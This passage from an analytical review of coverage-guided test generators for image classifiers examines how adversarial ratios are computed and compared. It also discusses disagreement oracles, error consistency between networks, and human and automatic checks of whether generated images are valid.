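In *DeepHunter* (2018), the fuzzer keeps a pool of images in batches, because a network can label many images at once. It selects a batch, decides how many mutants to make from each image, makes them, and discards meaningless ones, such as images in which a person could no longer recognise anything. The network then labels the remaining mutants, and the fuzzer uses their coverage to update the pool.

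In this loop, coverage guides the choice of what to mutate next, and the oracle determines what is counted.

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) uses a modified version of this design, but the basic loop has changed little. It starts with every test image that the classifier labels correctly and mutates these images with effects such as fog, rain, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. A mutant is a corner case if the classifier mislabels it. The paper tests 84 combinations of coverage criterion, seed-selection rule and dataset, using MNIST and three collections of colour images.

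The selection rule strongly affected how many seeds produced corner cases. With the rule from TensorFuzz, Odena and Goodfellow's fuzzer, only 6.99% of the seeds on average produced any. DeepHunter's rule raised this to 64.61%, and a new rule that spreads the mutations more evenly over the seeds raised it to 77.58%. If a seed produced no corner cases, the fuzzer may therefore have hardly mutated it.

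The choice of coverage criterion affected the running time much more than the coverage achieved. A full run took about 128 minutes with the fastest criterion, which compares an image's internal representation with the centre of each class. The slowest, which divides every neuron's range into sections and tracks each one, took more than two days. If two testers stop after the same number of hours, the one using the faster criterion will have tried many more images.

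### More time and more freedom

In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran Adapt on four classifiers for 5, 10 and 20 minutes, and their results clearly show the effect of time. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
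| MNIST | 2,125 | 4,521 | 8,943 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5,485 | 10,433 | 21,872 |
| SVHN | 8,401 | 17,429 | 33,692 |
| CIFAR10 | 1,911 | 3,722 | 6,947 |

The count roughly doubles whenever the time doubles, with no clear sign of levelling off. Wang and colleagues' own fuzzer has an objective similar to DeepXplore's but needs only one model. It raises the probabilities of the runner-up labels, lowers that of the current label, and adds a term based on the gradient of the model's loss. Its counts followed the same pattern, averaging 3,313, 6,712 and 13,667. So a tester can get "thousands of corner cases" just by letting the program run for ten minutes.

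The number of attempts a tool can make in a given time also depends on the network's speed. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, Adapt made about 31,900 altered images per seed in ten minutes on LeNet-4, but only about 8,500 in an hour on ResNet50, a far larger network. A tool can find fewer corner cases in a slow network than in a fast one merely because it had fewer tries.

The number of corner cases also depends on which changes the generator may make. Lee and colleagues limited every tool to a small average distance from the seed, and TensorFuzz found no adversarial inputs in any experiment, even though it made more mutants than any other tool. Vekariya and colleagues set no such limit, because fog or a change of light alters nearly every pixel, and their fuzzer found corner cases for most seeds under two of the three selection rules. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate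 the effect of the limit, but for a fixed set of altered images, loosening it can only add corner cases.

### Generators that use image models

A mutation such as blur can make only one kind of change to a seed image. Generative image models, which learn from many examples to produce new images, can make a much wider range of changes.

*CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) is an early example. It trains a CycleGAN, a model that converts images from one style to another and back, and uses the round trip to make a slightly altered copy of each seed. A second network compares each copy with its seed, and the tool discards copies that are too dissimilar. It then adds the copies that raise neuron coverage to the test suite. Zhang and colleagues call the copies adversarial examples, but the main loop never checks whether the classifier's label has changed. Counting the images in the suite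 would therefore count coverage gains, and the classifier might label some or even most of those images correctly.

*DiffGAN* (2024) again looks for disagreement between models. It uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image. A genetic search alters the latent vectors rather than the pixels, keeping and recombining the ones that work best. The paper counts "triggering inputs", on which the compared models disagree, and reports about four times as many as an earlier tool, DRfuzz, found with the same testing budget. The models under test were the same, and the paper attributes the larger count to the wider range of images that a GAN can produce.

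Chen (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, also works in the latent space but changes meaningful attributes of the image one at a time. This helps find which attribute causes the misbehaviour, for example because the model relies on it as a shortcut. Chen compares the generator with others by how well it finds decision boundaries and robustness failures, so the number of corner cases matters less here.

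*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that needs no seed image. It uses a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The tool runs the classifier on the picture, computes how far the result is from the desired failure, and follows the gradient back through all the denoising steps. It uses that gradient to change the weights of a small auxiliary network that steers the diffusion model, rather than to change pixels as DeepXplore would. The diffusion model's own weights stay fixed. The tool then makes the picture again with the new auxiliary weights, and repeats the process until the classifier fails in the intended way.

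The method is meant to change the picture while preserving its true label, and an image counts as a failure if the classifier's label differs from the oracle's. Weissl and colleagues report 20% to 100% more "relevant" failure-inducing test cases than existing generators at a comparable running time. The method uses no seeds, so the count isn't capped by a set of 2,000 images. The tester can always draw more noise and continue, so the number of failures means little without the number of attempts.

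## How is the adversarial ratio computed, and which ratios can be compared?

To relate the number of corner cases to the effort behind it, researchers divide it by the size of some base:

$$\text{adversarial ratio} = \frac{\text{corner cases or adversarial examples found}}{\text{size of the base}}$$

Adversarial ratios are hard to compare because papers use different denominators. Some divide by all the images the classifier labelled during the test, some by the pairs of original and altered images in the finished suite, some by the seeds the generator attacked, and some by the images the tool kept. One run can therefore have several correct adversarial ratios.

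### One run, three ratios

Suppose a generator starts from 1,000 seeds and makes five altered copies of each, so the classifier labels 5,000 new images. The generator discards copies that look too different from their seeds or don't increase coverage, and keeps 750. Of these, 600 are adversarial, each from a different seed.

| Base | Calculation | Adversarial ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds attacked | 600/1,000 | 60% |
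| Images executed | 600/5,000 | 12% |
| Images kept | 600/750 | 80% |

If the tool pairs each kept image with its seed, the ratio over test pairs is also 80%.

The 12% reflects how much work the search took, since the classifier had to label about eight images for each adversarial one. The 80% depends heavily on the filter. A tool that kept only images with a changed label would have a ratio of 100% for any classifier, as long as it found at least one adversarial example.

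The 60% is also the attack success rate, the share of seeds for which the search found at least one adversarial example. The two figures are equal here only because no seed produced more than one. If 150 of the seeds had produced all 600 images, four each, the ratio of images to seeds would still be 60%, but the attack success rate would be 15%. The ratio of cases to seeds can also exceed 100%, and would be 107,970% for the DLFuzz run that found an average of 1,079.7 adversarial inputs per seed.

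Testers also have to decide whether to count seeds that the classifier already gets wrong, or on which the compared models already disagree. Suppose there are 20 such seeds among the 1,000, and the tool counted all 20 among its 600 cases. Excluding them from both counts changes the ratio from 60% to 580/980, or 59.2%. The correction can be large with a less accurate classifier. If there were 300 such seeds, all counted among the 600 cases, the ratio would fall to 300/700, or 42.9%.

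*testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) computes the adversarial ratio as a share of the images kept for testing. The tool tests recurrent networks, which read an input piece by piece, such as an MNIST image one row at a time. It rejects any altered image beyond a set Euclidean distance from the original image and counts how many of the remaining images the network misclassifies. The user can keep all the valid images (2,000 in the paper's example) or ask for a minimal test suite that reaches the required coverage.

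That option can greatly change the ratio. One of the tool's coverage criteria has only 28 conditions in this example, one for each row of the image, so a minimal suite for it needs at most 28 images. If 100 of the 2,000 images were adversarial, the full suite would have a ratio of 5%, but the minimal suite could in principle have any ratio from 0% to 100%, depending on which images the tool picked.

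### DeepCT: a tenth of the tests, but every seed

*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepCT, a tool that adapts combinatorial testing from ordinary software. Combinatorial testing tries all combinations of a few settings at a time, because trying every combination of all the settings would take too long. DeepCT treats each neuron as a setting that is either on or off, so two neurons in the same layer have four possible combinations. The tool goes layer by layer, using a linear programming solver to look for images that produce combinations not yet seen. Guo and colleagues warn that this can take a great deal of computation for large models because there are so many combinations.

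Ma and colleagues tested two small MNIST networks with 1,000 seeds that both networks labelled correctly. They first made 10,000 random alterations of each seed, changing every pixel by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This produced adversarial examples for 194 seeds on one network and 178 on the other, or 266 different seeds. They then removed all 266, because such fragile seeds produce enough adversarial examples to inflate the overall ratio.

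Ma and colleagues picked 50 of the remaining 734 seeds at random and ran DeepCT on them. It found adversarial examples for all 50 on both networks, an attack success rate of 100%. But the adversarial ratio, which they computed over the generated tests, was only 9.91% for one network and 9.98% for the other. *DeepCT*, the later conference version by Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, gives the same figures but labels them as a percentage of adversarial tests.

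Random testing has a ratio of 0.00% in the results table because Ma and colleagues had already removed every seed on which it succeeded. On the original 1,000 seeds, random testing had an attack success rate of 19.4% for one network and 17.8% for the other.

DeepCT's ratio also depends heavily on when the tester stops. The paper gives running totals after each layer, from which we can estimate the ratio among the tests added for that layer:

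| Network | Layer | Total tests | Ratio so far | Tests added | Estimated ratio among added tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers | 1 | 4,073 | 0.29% | 4,073 | 0.3% |
| | 2 | 6,768 | 2.17% | 2,695 | 5% |
| | 3 | 8,032 | 9.91% | 1,264 | 51% |
| Five hidden layers | 1 | 8,547 | 1.87% | 8,547 | 2% |
| | 2 | 11,573 | 3.53% | 3,026 | 8% |
| | 3 | 13,129 | 8.84% | 1,556 | 48% |
| | 4 | 13,217 | 9.35% | 88 | 85% |
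| | 5 | 13,351 | 9.98% | 134 | 72% |

The published totals appear to be averages per seed, so the last column is only approximate, but the difference between layers is clear. The thousands of tests for the first layer produced few adversarial examples, which kept the overall ratio low, while most of the tests for the last two layers of the larger network were adversarial. Perhaps the combinations still missing by then required unusual images. Reporting only those two layers would give a ratio of about 77% instead of 10%, with the same tool, network and seeds.

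### DeepCover: a fair comparison of four criteria

Sun and colleagues measure adversarial examples as a percentage of all test pairs in the suite. Their tool, DeepCover, adds a pair of images to the suite only if the pair meets a coverage condition. The denominator therefore excludes failed searches, which makes it more like a count of images kept than a count of images executed.

Each condition concerns a neuron and another neuron in the next layer. Sun and colleagues have four versions, depending on whether each neuron must switch on or off or only change its value. They applied all four to ten MNIST networks:

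| First neuron | Neuron in the next layer | Lowest ratio | Mean ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | Switches | 5.8% | 9.8% | 18.9% |
| Changes value | Switches | 5.0% | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| Switches | Changes value | 2.4% | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| Changes value | Changes value | 4.5% | 10.2% | 21.1% |

The comparison is useful because every row uses the same networks, solver, oracle and base. On one network, changing the criterion raised the ratio from 6.7% to 21.1%, although both criteria reached 100% coverage. The criterion in the third row had the lowest ratio on all ten networks, but no criterion had the highest on all of them.

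The reason for the difference is less clear. In the third row, the next-layer neuron's value had to at least double, while in the fourth it had to grow at least fivefold. A larger change inside the network is probably more likely to change the label, so these thresholds, which Sun and colleagues describe as experimental, may explain some of the difference.

Their tests of VGG-16, a much larger network, show why an adversarial ratio should be reported with the distance between the adversarial images and the originals. With conditions on small groups of neurons, 10.5% to 14.6% of the suite was adversarial. A version that required neurons to exceed their highest training values raised this to 22.7%, but the adversarial images were much further from the originals. Someone who looked only at the ratio would prefer the second suite, even though its changes to the images are less subtle.

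### Sekhon and Fleming's triplets

Sekhon and Fleming wanted a criterion that combines ideas from DeepCover, which tests how a neuron affects the next layer, and DeepCT, which tests combinations within a layer. Their criterion uses triplets of two neurons in one layer and one in the next. For each of the three pairs in a triplet, the test suite must produce all four combinations of on and off.

Four images can be enough. Call the two neurons in the first layer a and b, and the one in the next layer c:

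| Image | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations, so the triplet is fully covered, although the four images produce only half of the eight possible patterns of three neurons. The network may be unable to produce some of these patterns. For example, a neuron that fires on every image prevents full coverage of any triplet that contains it.

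The number of triplets grows quickly with the size of the layers. LeNet-5 has 268 neurons but 651,720 triplets, and updating their coverage took an average of 2.08 seconds. Sekhon and Fleming had not yet tested whether the method scales to larger networks.

Ten random images achieved 8.9% coverage under the new criterion, averaged over LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. After 550 guided tests, coverage reached 31%, compared with 98.5% for neuron coverage. In LeNet-1, coverage was only about 11.6%, because the most common pattern was for all the neurons to fire, so combinations with an inactive neuron were rare. Sekhon and Fleming consider the low coverage from random images an advantage. A criterion that tests satisfy too easily is a poor guide, but the difficulty of satisfying this one does not by itself show that covering more triplets will reveal more errors.

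One of Sekhon and Fleming's comparisons also looks doubtful. They say that ten random images reach 30.5% neuron coverage on average with a threshold of 0. That is exactly the average of the three LeNet figures in the DeepXplore paper, which Pei and colleagues obtained with a threshold of 0.75. The match might be a coincidence, but Sekhon and Fleming also report that two images can activate every neuron in LeNet-1, which is hard to reconcile with such a low average at a threshold of 0. If they took the 30.5% from the DeepXplore paper, the two criteria had different thresholds and the contrast with 8.9% is probably misleading.

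To generate tests, they adapted DeepXplore's gradient search. The tool randomly picks a triplet that is not fully covered and finds a missing combination. If the missing combination has a and c on and b off, the tool tries to increase

$$F(x) = \phi(x, a) - \phi(x, b) + \phi(x, c)$$

where $\phi(x, n)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on image $x$. It also tries to make the three LeNets disagree. The only alteration it can make is to change the brightness, and the oracle, as in DeepXplore, is disagreement between the networks. These are the conditions behind the 483 corner cases in 550 inputs.

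### Why 87.8% does not beat 10%

Sekhon and Fleming compare their 87.8% with a maximum of 11% for DeepCover and less than 10% for DeepCT, on networks of similar size. They conclude that the results confirm the importance of a finer coverage criterion. But the three studies differ in almost everything that affects the ratio:

| | Sekhon and Fleming | DeepCover | DeepCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Inputs tested | Test pairs | Generated tests |
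| Aim of the search | Disagreement and coverage | Coverage with a small change | Coverage with a small change |
| Oracle | Labels from other models | Label of a nearby image | Label of the seed |
| Networks | Three LeNets | Ten fully connected networks | Two fully connected networks |
| Treatment of seeds | Includes seeds on which the models already disagree | Uses images with known labels | Excludes seeds that random testing could break |

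The most important difference is probably the aim of the search. Sekhon and Fleming's generator searches directly for inputs that make the models disagree, while the other two search for coverage and check the labels afterwards. We would therefore expect a high ratio from their generator even with a poor coverage criterion. DeepXplore, with ordinary neuron coverage and only brightness changes, found differences in 64.5% of its attempts on the same three network designs, with individual networks ranging from 41% to 98%. The gap between this and Sekhon and Fleming's 87.8% is weak evidence for triplets, because the ratio varies so much between networks and the seeds and numbers of steps may also differ.

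The base probably favours Sekhon and Fleming as well. They appear to count at most one corner case for each of the 550 inputs, so their ratio is similar to an attack success rate. DeepCT scored 100% by that measure, on seeds that Ma and colleagues had selected because they were hard to break. DeepCT made thousands of attempts per seed, so this does not show that it is the better tool either, but it does show that the ranking depends on the base.

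The seeds on which the models already disagree affect the ratio much less. The LeNets in the DeepXplore paper had error rates of 1.67%, 1.41% and 1.04%. Two models can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so the LeNets would disagree on at most 4.12% of ordinary test images, the sum of those rates, or about 23 out of 550. If Sekhon and Fleming's networks were similarly accurate and their seeds were ordinary test images, excluding those 23 would give 460/527, or 87.3%.

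The two figures Sekhon and Fleming use for comparison also have problems, though correcting them would not close the gap. The 11% is below the maximum in the April 2019 version of the DeepCover paper, where the ratio reached 21.1% even on the small MNIST networks. Sekhon and Fleming cite the 2018 version, so they presumably took the number from there. They also say that DeepCT's ratio was for 10,000 test inputs, but in the DeepCT paper the rows with 10,000 tests are for random testing. DeepCT's own ratios came from 8,032 and 13,351 tests.

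Sekhon and Fleming could have tested their claim with a much simpler experiment. They could have run their generator three times on the same networks and the same 550 seeds, with the same oracle and number of steps, guided once by triplets, once by neuron coverage, and once with no coverage term. If the first run had clearly found more corner cases than the other two, the difference could have been attributed to the triplet criterion. They report how much neuron coverage their guided generation achieved, but not how many corner cases the generator finds without triplets. Their 87.8% therefore shows that the whole procedure often makes three small networks disagree, but not that the triplet criterion contributes to this result.

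They acknowledge that their generator and oracle share the weaknesses of earlier methods. In their experiments, the comparison between models missed some errors and flagged several correct answers as corner cases.

### Good tests or a weak model?

Researchers also disagree about whether a high ratio is good. Sekhon and Fleming want the ratio to be high because they are judging the tests. Sun and colleagues write that a network with high coverage and a low percentage of adversarial examples "is considered robust". Huang and colleagues likewise use the percentage of adversarial examples in testRNN to estimate a network's robustness under a given coverage criterion.

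Sun and colleagues use both interpretations. In the same set of experiments, they cite the "significant portion" of adversarial examples as evidence that their criteria are useful. The journal version by Sun, Huang and colleagues, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, also treats adversarial examples as a proxy for bugs when judging the criteria. The two interpretations are compatible because a ratio depends on both the model and the tests, but a single ratio cannot show which of the two is responsible.

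Suppose two generators test two models, with these ratios:

| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 40% |
| Model B | 20% | 80% |

Model A has a lower ratio than model B with either generator, and generator 2 finds more cases than generator 1 in either model. If one paper tested A with generator 2 and another tested B with generator 1, readers without the full table would see 40% for A and 20% for B, and might wrongly conclude that B is more robust.

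To compare models, a tester has to use the same seeds, generator settings, permitted alterations, distance limit, number of attempts, oracle and base for each. Preferably, the seeds should include only images that every model labels correctly. The coverage criterion and the level of coverage should also match, because a low ratio may just mean that the search has barely begun. Even then, a gradient-based generator will produce different images for each model, since it uses that model's own gradients. With a cross-model oracle, the reference models must also stay the same. In Sekhon and Fleming's experiment, replacing one LeNet could change the results for the other two.

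To compare tests, a tester has to keep the model the same and change only the part being studied. If that part is the coverage criterion, the rest of the generator must work as before. If it is the whole generator, the search methods can differ, but the tester should still fix the seeds, the permitted changes, the budget, the oracle and the base. The budget needs particular care because one tool may take much longer than another on the same number of images.

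### Six networks and four generators

*Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2024) uses the ratio to judge a new generator, DeepSearch. DeepSearch alters the brightness, contrast or blur of different regions of an image, and uses an evolutionary algorithm to find combinations of changes that increase three coverage criteria at once. Li and colleagues ran it and three other tools on six image classifiers. For each experiment, they took 16 samples of 64 images, or 1,024 in total.

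| Network | DeepSearch | DeepSmartFuzzer | DeepHunter | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 8.4% | 8.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| LeNet-4 | 7.2% | 7.0% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| LeNet-5 | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-CNN | 64.6% | 66.0% | 61.4% | 60.7% |
| VGG-16 | 53.4% | 51.9% | 49.5% | 47.0% |
| VGG-19 | 52.2% | 50.5% | 49.3% | 48.4% |

Li and colleagues take a high ratio as a sign of effective tests and conclude that their tool, which has the highest ratio on four of the six networks, generally outperforms the others. They suggest that DeepHunter did better on LeNet-1 because its shifts and rotations can break the rules meant to preserve an image's meaning, so its higher ratio there may partly reflect unfair test images.

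However, the choice of network affects the ratio far more than the choice of tool. The four tools' ratios differ by at most about 6.4 percentage points on any one network, while each tool's ratios vary by at least 57 points across networks. The tools still differ in relative terms on the easier networks. On LeNet-5, for example, DeepSearch found about three times as many adversarial images as TensorFuzz. But a ratio of 60% in this study mostly reflects the use of CIFAR-CNN, whose ordinary accuracy was only 77.68%.

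Li and colleagues do not say that they excluded seeds the model already misclassified. With an accuracy of 77.68%, CIFAR-CNN would misclassify about 229 of 1,024 ordinary test images without any alteration. If DeepSearch's 662 adversarial images on CIFAR-CNN included all of those, removing them from both counts would lower the ratio from 64.6% to 433/795, or 54.5%. On LeNet-5, the same correction would lower it by only about one point, from 6.0% to 5.0%. Including misclassified seeds can therefore exaggerate the difference between an accurate model and an inaccurate one.

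The percentages also depend on which count is used as the numerator. DeepSearch has one count per network because it works on all three coverage criteria together, but the older tools have a separate count for each criterion. Their published percentages match the largest of the three counts divided by 1,024. On LeNet-1, TensorFuzz found 78, 24 or 11 adversarial images depending on the criterion, so its ratio could have been 7.6%, 2.3% or 1.1%. Using the best result favors the older tools, so DeepSearch's lead on four networks is somewhat more convincing.

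The LeNet results are also a good check on the 87.8%. Li and colleagues list the same accuracies for their three LeNets as the DeepXplore paper, so they probably used the same trained networks. Sekhon and Fleming used the same designs and ran DeepXplore's code for their neuron coverage results. Yet no tool in the 2024 study had a ratio above 9.8% on any LeNet. Both studies seem to divide by the number of starting images, so the roughly ninefold difference probably comes mainly from the generator and the oracle, and is not evidence that the LeNets became more robust.

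All of these networks are now outdated, but the choice of denominator still affects which ratios can be compared. Vekariya and colleagues (2026) report an attack success rate, the share of seeds that produced at least one corner case. Their fuzzer made many mutants, so the share of mutants that were corner cases would be a different number. Neither could be compared directly with a DeepCover ratio, which is calculated over test pairs.

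## How many of the counted cases are real errors?

Even with a sensible base, a ratio is wrong if the count is wrong. When a tool reports 500 corner cases, its oracle has flagged 500 images, some of which may not be errors. The oracle may have flagged an image that the model classified correctly, or the generator may have changed the image so much that it no longer shows a digit or shows a different digit from its seed. The count can also be too low, because the oracle misses some errors, especially those that all the compared models share.

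### Disagreement as a sign of error

Sekhon and Fleming acknowledge that their comparison of three LeNets misses some errors and flags some correct answers. They do not say how many of each, so a reader cannot correct their count of 483. They also suggest that models might share mistakes because many tasks have few implementations, and the same experts may have built them all with the same methods.

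Pei and colleagues were more optimistic and thought that independently built networks would rarely share a mistake. They did not measure how often this happens. DeepXplore's results cannot show it either, because the tool saves nothing when all three networks make the same mistake at the same step, such as answering "1" for a darkened 7.

### Do classifiers fail on the same images?

Two classifiers that are each 99% accurate will agree on most images even if they have nothing in common, so their raw rate of agreement is hard to interpret. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency. They record only whether each answer is right or wrong. If two classifiers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ make their errors independently, the expected share of images on which both are right or both are wrong is

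$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Error consistency compares this with the observed share, $c_{obs}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

A value of 0 means that the errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and 1 means that the two classifiers fail on exactly the same images. For two classifiers with 99% accuracy and 10,000 test images, the difference is large:

| | $\kappa = 0$ | $\kappa = 0.5$ |
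|---|---|---|
| Errors by each classifier | 100 | 100 |
| Images that both get wrong | 1 | About 50 |
| Images that exactly one gets wrong | 198 | 99 |

If the classifiers' errors are independent, checking for disagreement finds at least 198 of the 199 images that cause an error. With a consistency of 0.5, it could miss about 50 of 150 such images. It would miss fewer if the classifiers sometimes gave different wrong labels to the same image.

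The 0.5 is invented, but Geirhos and colleagues did find a strong overlap between networks' errors. They compared people with sixteen standard networks trained on ImageNet, using line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three experiments, the networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's errors were, even though people were more accurate, averaging 75% on the silhouettes against 54% for the networks. The type of network made little difference. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero in two of the three experiments.

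This is fairly strong evidence against the assumption that separately designed networks fail independently. We can't use it to estimate how many errors DeepXplore missed, because the images were of a different kind and the measure doesn't account for whether two wrong labels match. The networks were also trained on the same ImageNet data, but so were most of the classifiers that testers compare.

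These networks are now old, but *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports a similar pattern among later models. Ordinary classifiers, which learn to assign labels directly, again had error patterns similar to each other, while classifiers built from generative image models such as Imagen made errors more like those of people. A tester might therefore gain more by adding a generative classifier to the comparison than another network of the usual type, although the paper does not report testing one as an oracle.

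People and models still tend to make different mistakes. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unusual images for models trained on web-scale data, reports error consistencies between models and people of 0.15 to 0.45. This is partly why a person's label is still a useful check on a model.

### Automatic detectors of invalid images

A valid input is an image that belongs to the classifier's task and has a label people agree on. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, estimated how many generated tests are invalid without asking people. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on digits usually reconstructs digits well and other images badly. They chose the reconstruction score that best separated MNIST digits from pictures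 of clothing as a cutoff, and treated every generated image below it as invalid. This cutoff wrongly rejected 0.3% of the ordinary digits and wrongly accepted 1.42% of the clothing pictures. For SVHN's house numbers, the corresponding rates were 2.4% and 6.19%.

They then tested eight networks, four for each dataset, with three generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 random seeds per dataset, while DeepConcolic, which solves for inputs that meet coverage conditions, used a single seed and ran for up to 12 hours. The detector rejected 42% of the generated tests on average, and between 73% and 100% in the worst cases.

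The share of invalid tests depended heavily on the alteration and the network. Among DeepXplore's MNIST images, covering part of the digit with a rectangle made over 90% of the tests invalid, while adding small patches made under 1% invalid. Changing the brightness, the only alteration in Sekhon and Fleming's experiment, made 94% invalid on LeNet-1 and 63% on LeNet-5, but less than 1% on LeNet-4. The detector rejected every image from DeepConcolic.

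Dola and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second detector, PixelCNN++, a generative model that estimates the probability of an image directly. It rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST tests, whereas the autoencoder had rejected 36% to 46% of them on three of the networks and under 1% on the fourth. Both detectors were almost perfect at telling digits from clothes, but that task is easy, and success at it does not show where to set the threshold for rejecting a slightly damaged digit.

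Dola and colleagues also added the autoencoder to DeepXplore's objective, so that the search favours images the autoencoder reconstructs well. With 200 seeds, the number of difference-inducing inputs that passed the detector rose from 1 to 29 on LeNet-1 and from 3 to 56 on LeNet-5. Across all eight networks, the average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But the same detector was used to guide the search and to check the results, so these gains are meaningful only to the extent that it identifies valid images correctly.

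### Human judgements of validity and labels

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people on a crowdsourcing platform to judge images that classifiers had misclassified. Five generators each made 100 such images of the digit 5 for MNIST and another 100 for SVHN. Four of the generators also made 20 misclassified images of pizza for an ImageNet network. Two people chose a class for each image, or answered that it did not show a digit or a real object. Each survey also contained an obvious image to catch people answering at random.

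The study included five tools. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations work in the latent space of a generative model, and DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing and moves its control points. The table gives the percentage of images that people judged valid, the percentage of valid images that kept the seed's label, and the product of the two, which estimates the share of real errors.

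| Generator | MNIST: valid | Label kept | Real errors | SVHN: valid | Label kept | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 75% | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 53% | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 93% | 61% | 9% | 5% |

All five generators would tie on a count of misclassifications, with 100 each on either dataset. After the human check, their estimated shares of real errors on SVHN range from 5% to 61%.

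A valid image may no longer match its original label, as Sinvad's SVHN results show. Most of the images looked like real house numbers, but they usually no longer showed the 5 they started from. In one example, people saw a clear "1". If the classifier also answers "1", it is right, but the oracle counts a failure because the seed was a 5. The ImageNet results were better overall. For every generator, at least 83% of the valid images kept their label, although people judged only 60% of Sinvad's images valid, and the two assessors agreed on the validity of only half of them.

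Riccio and Tonella left out images when the two assessors disagreed about whether they were valid. For SVHN, this removed between 24 and 32 of each generator's 100 images. Many of these were probably hard to read, so leaving them out likely makes the generators look better than they are. If we counted every disputed image as a false alarm, DeepXplore's share of real errors on SVHN would fall from 61% to about 41%.

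The study also tested the automatic detectors, including the autoencoder method of Dola and colleagues. Overall, the detectors agreed with people on 78% of the images, but they did very badly on DeepXplore's MNIST digits. The two assessors agreed on 93 of these images, accepting 75 and rejecting 18. The autoencoder method accepted only 10 of the 75 and all of the 18, so it matched the assessors' judgement on only 10 of the 93 images.

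Riccio and Tonella explain that the autoencoder was trained only on digits with a black background, so even a faint grey background made it reject a readable digit. On ImageNet, the detectors accepted every image, including scenes that people found meaningless. The 42% from Dola and colleagues is therefore a poor estimate of how many images people would reject, and it is probably too high for DeepXplore's digits. It also doesn't account for changed labels, which were the larger problem for several generators.

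These percentages don't apply directly to the 87.8%, because Riccio and Tonella modified DeepXplore to attack a single network, checked its answers against the seed image's label, and used only one digit class. A comparison between models is less vulnerable to changed labels. If a 5 has become a clear 6 and the models disagree about it, at least one of them is still wrong. Disagreement about an unreadable grey square, however, is not evidence that either model is better at reading digits.

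### Better classifiers can produce more false alarms

In an earlier experiment that Riccio and Tonella mention, failure-inducing images were more likely to be invalid when the classifier was good. One possible reason is that a good classifier makes fewer real errors, so false alarms make up a larger share of its failures. Suppose a generator alters 1,000 images and accidentally turns 50 of them into a different digit. Two classifiers read all 50 correctly, but the oracle compares their answers with the original digits and counts 50 failures for each, regardless of how many real errors each makes on the other 950.

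| | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors on the other 950 images | 200 | 10 |
| False alarms | 50 | 50 |
| Corner cases counted | 250 | 60 |
| Share that are real errors | 80% | 17% |

The generator produces invalid images at the same rate in both columns. A false-alarm rate measured on an old LeNet may therefore be too low for a more accurate classifier, even with the same generator.

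A validity check that samples all the altered images, not just the failures, can understate the share of false alarms among the failures. *DILLEMA* (2025), which alters photographs with diffusion and language models, reports one of the best results so far. In a random sample of 300 altered ImageNet images, human evaluators found only one that no longer matched its label. The sample came from all the generated images, so the share among the misclassified ones could be higher. If the classifier had failed on 10% of the sample, or 30 images, and the mislabeled image was among them, about 3% of the failures would have been false alarms. That is still very low, and it shows that an image can change a lot and still match its label. The results for driving scenes were more mixed. Evaluators could agree on only 13 images, and the pedestrian was still present in 11 of them (84.6%).

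*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) reports much lower validity for images from a generative model. Two assessors who did not see the classifier's answer judged images on which its label had flipped. On MNIST, 11 of 25 images (44%) were valid examples of their class when the generator used its latent space without restriction. Restricting it to more typical images raised the share to 80% at the best setting. With 25 images, the 95% interval around the 44% is about 27% to 63%, but the improvement fits Riccio and Tonella's advice to explore latent spaces carefully.

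Other recent work tries to make human checks more informative or less work. Weissl and colleagues ask evaluators separately whether an image keeps its label and how realistic it looks, and they report the share of "unsure" answers instead of dropping them. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) uses a program that learns from people's labels for some of the images and chooses which images they see next. The paper compares each altered image with the original by several measures and finds that pixel-level and feature-level measures mostly provide different information. A single distance limit is therefore unlikely to replace people.

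### Strange images can still be useful

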